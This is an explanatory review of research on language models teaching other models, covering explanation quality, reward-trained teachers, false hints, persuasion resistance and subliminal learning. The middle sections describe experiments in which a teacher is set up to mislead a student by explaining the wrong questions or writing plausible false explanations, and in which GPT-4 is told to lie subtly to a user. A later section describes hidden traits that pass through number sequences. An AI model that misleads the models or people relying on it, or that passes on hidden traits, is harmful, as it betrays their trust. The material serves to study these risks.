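The teacher's explanations made no difference in the first round, when all three versions scored within a point of one another. They led in every later round, beating examples without explanations by 1 to 5 points. Results also varied by 1 to 5 points when the same test was repeated, so the final lead of 3.6 points is encouraging but uncertain. Even with the explanations, the student only reached about the 61.1% it scored in the first experiment with a few human-written examples in its prompt. A model teacher could save people the work of writing examples, but these results give no sign that it improves on human-written ones.

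Saha and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell with the student's own explanations because the student picked up its own bad reasoning. Wrong answers may also have contributed, as many of the answers in these examples were probably incorrect because expected utility favours questions the student is likely to get wrong.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) removed that complication. They gave four models six worked examples each, and when a model had got an example wrong, they had it explain the correct answer instead. On a test of recognising sarcasm, the models averaged 58.7% accuracy with no explanations, 55.6% with their own and 81.4% with explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. On a logic test, their own explanations raised accuracy from 67.1% to 87.7%, and o3-mini's raised it to 91.6%. So explanations from another model usually work better,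 as in the 2023 study, but a model's own can help a lot when they support the right answer.

The benefit was less clear in maths. On GSM8K, Dhaini and colleagues measured student accuracy of 72.4% without explanations and 76.8% with explanations by GPT-4o-mini. But accuracy was higher still, at 80.9%, when the prompt had no examples and told the models to reason step by step. Current models can often write their own reasoning without a demonstration, so a teacher's examples add less.

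An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about a model's own explanations. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that a model's own explanations worked better than human-written ones, and that explanations by others helped more the more they resembled the student's own. They then adapted a teacher with 7 billion parameters to a much larger student, GPT-3.5. The teacher's examples beat those of human teachers by about 5 points on medical questions. This supports personalization better than the 2023 result does.

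The AI company Sakana AI went further and trained a teacher on how well a student understood its explanations. In the method of Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, the teacher receives a problem with its solution and explains how to get from one to the other. The reward has two parts:

reward = student's understanding of the solution − λ × unfamiliarity of the explanation

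The first part of the reward is higher when the student, after reading the explanation, gives the correct solution a high probability. The second part compares the teacher's probabilities for each word of the explanation with those of a student that has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. Without the second part, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution. A student that has not seen the solution would give a jump straight to it a low probability, so the teacher has to proceed in steps that the student can follow. λ sets the weight of the second part.

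Cetin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher to explain about 17,000 problems and trained students on the explanations. A student of the same size rose from 39.2% to 49.5% on average across three maths and science tests, compared with 46.6% when it was trained on reasoning by the far larger DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter student rose 20 points, from 53.2% to 73.2%, compared with 71.5% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. More than half of that 1.7-point difference comes from one extra correct answer on a 30-question test.

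Here a weak teacher helped a stronger student, although the teacher had solutions only to the training problems and the student took the test without help. The result also suggests that a good explanation need not be closely tailored to the student, because the teacher had learned from the responses of a 7-billion-parameter student and its explanations still helped a student more than four times as large.

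## Tests with teachers that mislead

In their fifth experiment, Saha and colleagues tested whether a teacher can also make its student worse. They ran two tests on StrategyQA, with Flan-T5 XL teaching Flan-T5 Large. In one they changed which questions the teacher explains, and in the other the content of the explanations. The table shows the student's accuracy at each intervention budget, with the helpful teacher from the earlier experiment in the top row.

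| Teacher | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility first | 58.5% | 67.8% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Lowest expected utility first | 58.5% | 53.0% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 53.4% | 62.5% |
| False explanations in the prompt | 58.5% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 62.7% |

### Explaining the wrong questions

A helpful teacher saves for last the questions with the lowest expected utility, where it predicts that its explanation will do harm. Saha and colleagues reversed this ranking for the misaligned teacher, so that it explained those questions first. Its explanations were ordinary ones and were not meant to deceive.

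The student's accuracy fell to 53.0% at a 20% budget and to 50.8% at 60%, about the same as guessing. It then recovered, because the remaining questions were those on which the teacher's explanations helped most. At 100%, the order made no difference, and the student did about as well as with the helpful teacher.

These numbers follow almost entirely from the earlier experiment. When the helpful teacher's budget grew from 40% to 100%, it added the 60% of questions with the lowest expected utility, and accuracy fell by about 8 points. Subtracting the same 8 points from the student's unaided 58.5% gives about 50%, close to the 50.8% measured with the reversed ranking.

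The student can score below chance because it isn't guessing. It follows the teacher to some wrong answers and gets other questions right. When Saha and colleagues ranked questions by the student's actual confidence, the worst 40% of the explanations lowered its accuracy by about 19 points. Subtracting that loss suggests that a teacher that sent only those explanations would have left the student at about 40% accuracy.

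### False explanations

For the other test, the researchers edited human explanations by hand to make them plausible but false, and put them in the teacher's prompt with wrong answers. One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The true explanation says that repeated bending can make back pain worse and strawberries grow close to the ground, so the answer is no. The false version keeps the point about bending but says strawberries grow high up on a tree, which suggests yes. The researchers meant the teacher to learn from examples like this to mislead the student on new questions.

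At budgets from 20% to 80%, the deceiving teacher lowered the student's accuracy by only 1 to 3 points compared with the honest teacher, and accuracy stayed well above the 58.5% that the student reached alone. The smaller gaps are within the variation between repeated runs. Saha and colleagues also write that more than half of the deceiving explanations made the student's answer wrong. If that were literally true, accuracy at a 100% budget would be below 50%, but it was 62.7%. They infer the claim from how early accuracy starts to fall, which shows only that the explanations added after that point did more harm than good overall.

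The fall to chance therefore came from the teacher's choice of which questions to explain, and false content had little to do with it. But the comparison is uneven. The honest teacher in the false-content test has exactly the same scores as the teacher that chose questions by expected utility, which suggests that the deceiving teacher also explained the questions where it expected to help. Saha and colleagues report no test that combined false explanations with the harmful ranking.

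The combination would probably not have done much more damage. At a 100% budget, the ranking has no effect, and the false examples lowered the student's score by only 0.2 points. Applying the earlier subtraction to the deceiving teacher's results gives about 51% for its worst 60% of questions, no lower than with ordinary explanations. Perhaps the teacher kept writing mostly true explanations despite its prompt, but the study does not report how many were false.

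### What the misaligned teacher had to know

People who work on AI safety usually call a model misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In this study, the researchers supplied the goal. To produce the harmful ranking, they only reversed the order of the questions, and the model wrote its explanations as usual. The experiment measures how much damage a teacher could do, but gives no evidence about whether a model would try to mislead without such a set-up.

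Like the helpful ranking in the main results, the harmful ranking needs the gold labels. It works by passing on the teacher's unintentional mistakes, and without the labels the teacher could not tell which of its explanations were mistaken. A model that knew the answers could instead write a false explanation for any question. Flan-T5 XL answers only 68% of the questions correctly, so it was poorly suited to that kind of deception.

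The student cannot reject the teacher's explanation, because that explanation replaces the student's own reasoning. Saha and colleagues describe students in this setting as adopting explanations with unwarranted trust.

More reasoning would not necessarily help a misled model recover. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and let them continue. Most models recognised that a passage about an unrelated question was unhelpful when asked to judge it, but they tended to continue from it when it appeared as their own reasoning. Larger models were more easily distracted by short passages than smaller models were. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot when the inserted reasoning was incorrect, but accuracy stayed well below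 what the models achieved from scratch.

### Misleading assistants and false hints

Two studies from 2024 tested models that could weigh the misleading information against something else. In the experiment by Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, one model played a user who had to answer a four-option question about a long text. GPT-4 played the assistant, which had the text, and the user could ask it up to five questions. The assistant either had the correct answer and instructions to help, had the correct answer and instructions to lie subtly, or had a wrong answer marked as correct and instructions to help. These are the results with GPT-4 as the user too:

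| Assistant | User has no text | User has a summary | User has an excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 37% | 43% |
| Truthful | 88.0% | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Told to lie subtly | 81.0% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Given a wrong answer | 65.0% | 68.4% | 70.0% |

The wrong answer lowered the user's score by 23 points when the user had no text and by 15 when it had an excerpt, so the excerpt gave partial protection. The excerpt helped GPT-3.5 less, reducing its loss only from 19 points to 17.

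The instruction to lie did much less harm than the wrong answer, and Hou and colleagues think GPT-4's safety training may be the reason. Similarly, in the 2023 study, the teacher's unprompted mistakes hurt the student more than the falsehoods it was prompted to imitate. In both studies, a misled model could still do better than it would have alone, because the misleading source also passed on useful facts. A user who judged a misleading assistant by overall accuracy would therefore have good reason to keep consulting it.

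Hou and colleagues used a model in place of a human user. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes experiments in which people took a ten-question quiz while a model or another person tried to steer them towards correct or incorrect answers. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn money by succeeding.

*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) used a much simpler deception, adding a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions when A was wrong. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, the false hint reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 68% to 14% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 82% to 58%. Both models scored close to 100% when the hint was true, so the larger one was not simply ignoring hints.

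Size helped less when the larger model was already unsure of the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger Llama fell from 42% to 3%. Hints of this kind also give no reasons, so the main results provide little evidence about resistance to a false explanation. Samsami and colleagues tried only one misleading argument, about the running time of a sorting algorithm, and it fooled the smaller model but not the larger one.

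Models from 2026 still give up correct answers. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models 5,000 questions in five languages, first plainly and then with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to some source. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to the wrong option in the sentence:

switching rate = switches to the suggested wrong option / valid answers to questions first answered correctly

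The rate was 41.1% when the sentence credited a subject expert and 12.5% when it credited most people who had seen the question. For "another AI assistant", the closest match to a teacher model, the rate ranged from 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 18.1% with Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.4 at 7.0%. Across several kinds of source, the rate on English questions was 6.6% for those the other models found easy and 27.8% for hard ones.

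Some of this deference may be sensible. Gemma-4-31B switched in 1.3% of cases when the source was supposedly right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when it was supposedly right 90% of the time. A model should give weight to a reliable source when its own answer is uncertain, and nothing indicated to the model that the researchers had made the claim up. Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could. They also did not measure how often an irrelevant sentence caused the same switch, so the lowest rates may be partly noise.

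### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

A student that rejected everything would be safe from a misleading teacher but would learn nothing from a good one. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), which appeared at the NAACL language processing conference in 2025, addresses this problem. Its method, persuasion-balanced training, teaches a model to resist misleading persuasion and accept helpful persuasion.

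The training data come from conversations between two small models about trivia questions. One model argues for its answer with logic, emotion or claims of authority, while the other has instructions to be receptive or resistant. At each turn the researchers generate several alternative replies, so the conversation branches into a tree of up to four turns. Every reply gets a score:

score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of all direct replies to it

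Suppose one reply is just "I disagree", and two direct replies to it give the correct answer and end the conversation. The first reply scores 2, although it contains no answer. An alternative reply that gives in to a false claim, and leads to no correct answers, scores 0. The researchers pair such alternatives and train the model to prefer the one with the higher score. They balance the pairs so that the better reply resists persuasion in half of them and accepts it in the other half.

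They tested the result on conversations in which half of the persuasion attempts argued for a wrong answer and half for a correct one. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Persuasion towards a wrong answer | Persuasion towards a correct answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
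| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist left the model almost unable to accept corrections. It did not improve resistance in this test, but in another it reduced the rate at which the model adopted misinformation from 60.8% to 15.1%. Balanced training reduced that rate to 22.7%. It also stopped the model from backing down when a user merely asked "Are you sure?", a question that had lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%.

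Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the large model discuss StrategyQA questions with an 8-billion-parameter one. Without balanced training, the pair's average accuracy was 78.5% when the small model answered first and 73.2% when the large one did, because whichever model answered first was the first to be influenced. When the large model had balanced training, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively.

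Whether the trained model switched answers depended mainly on how probable it found its own answer and the proposed one. This protects it when it already favours the correct answer. But a student that lacks the relevant facts may still accept a plausible falsehood, and it needs a teacher most on those questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues add that resistance to persuasion could make models more stubborn and harder to control.

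### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also influence a student without any misleading explanation. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such traits can survive faithful paraphrasing of the training data, so checking the text's meaning may not be enough to stop them.

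The effect occurs most reliably when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of topics. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared in the open models they tested when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and in 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training.
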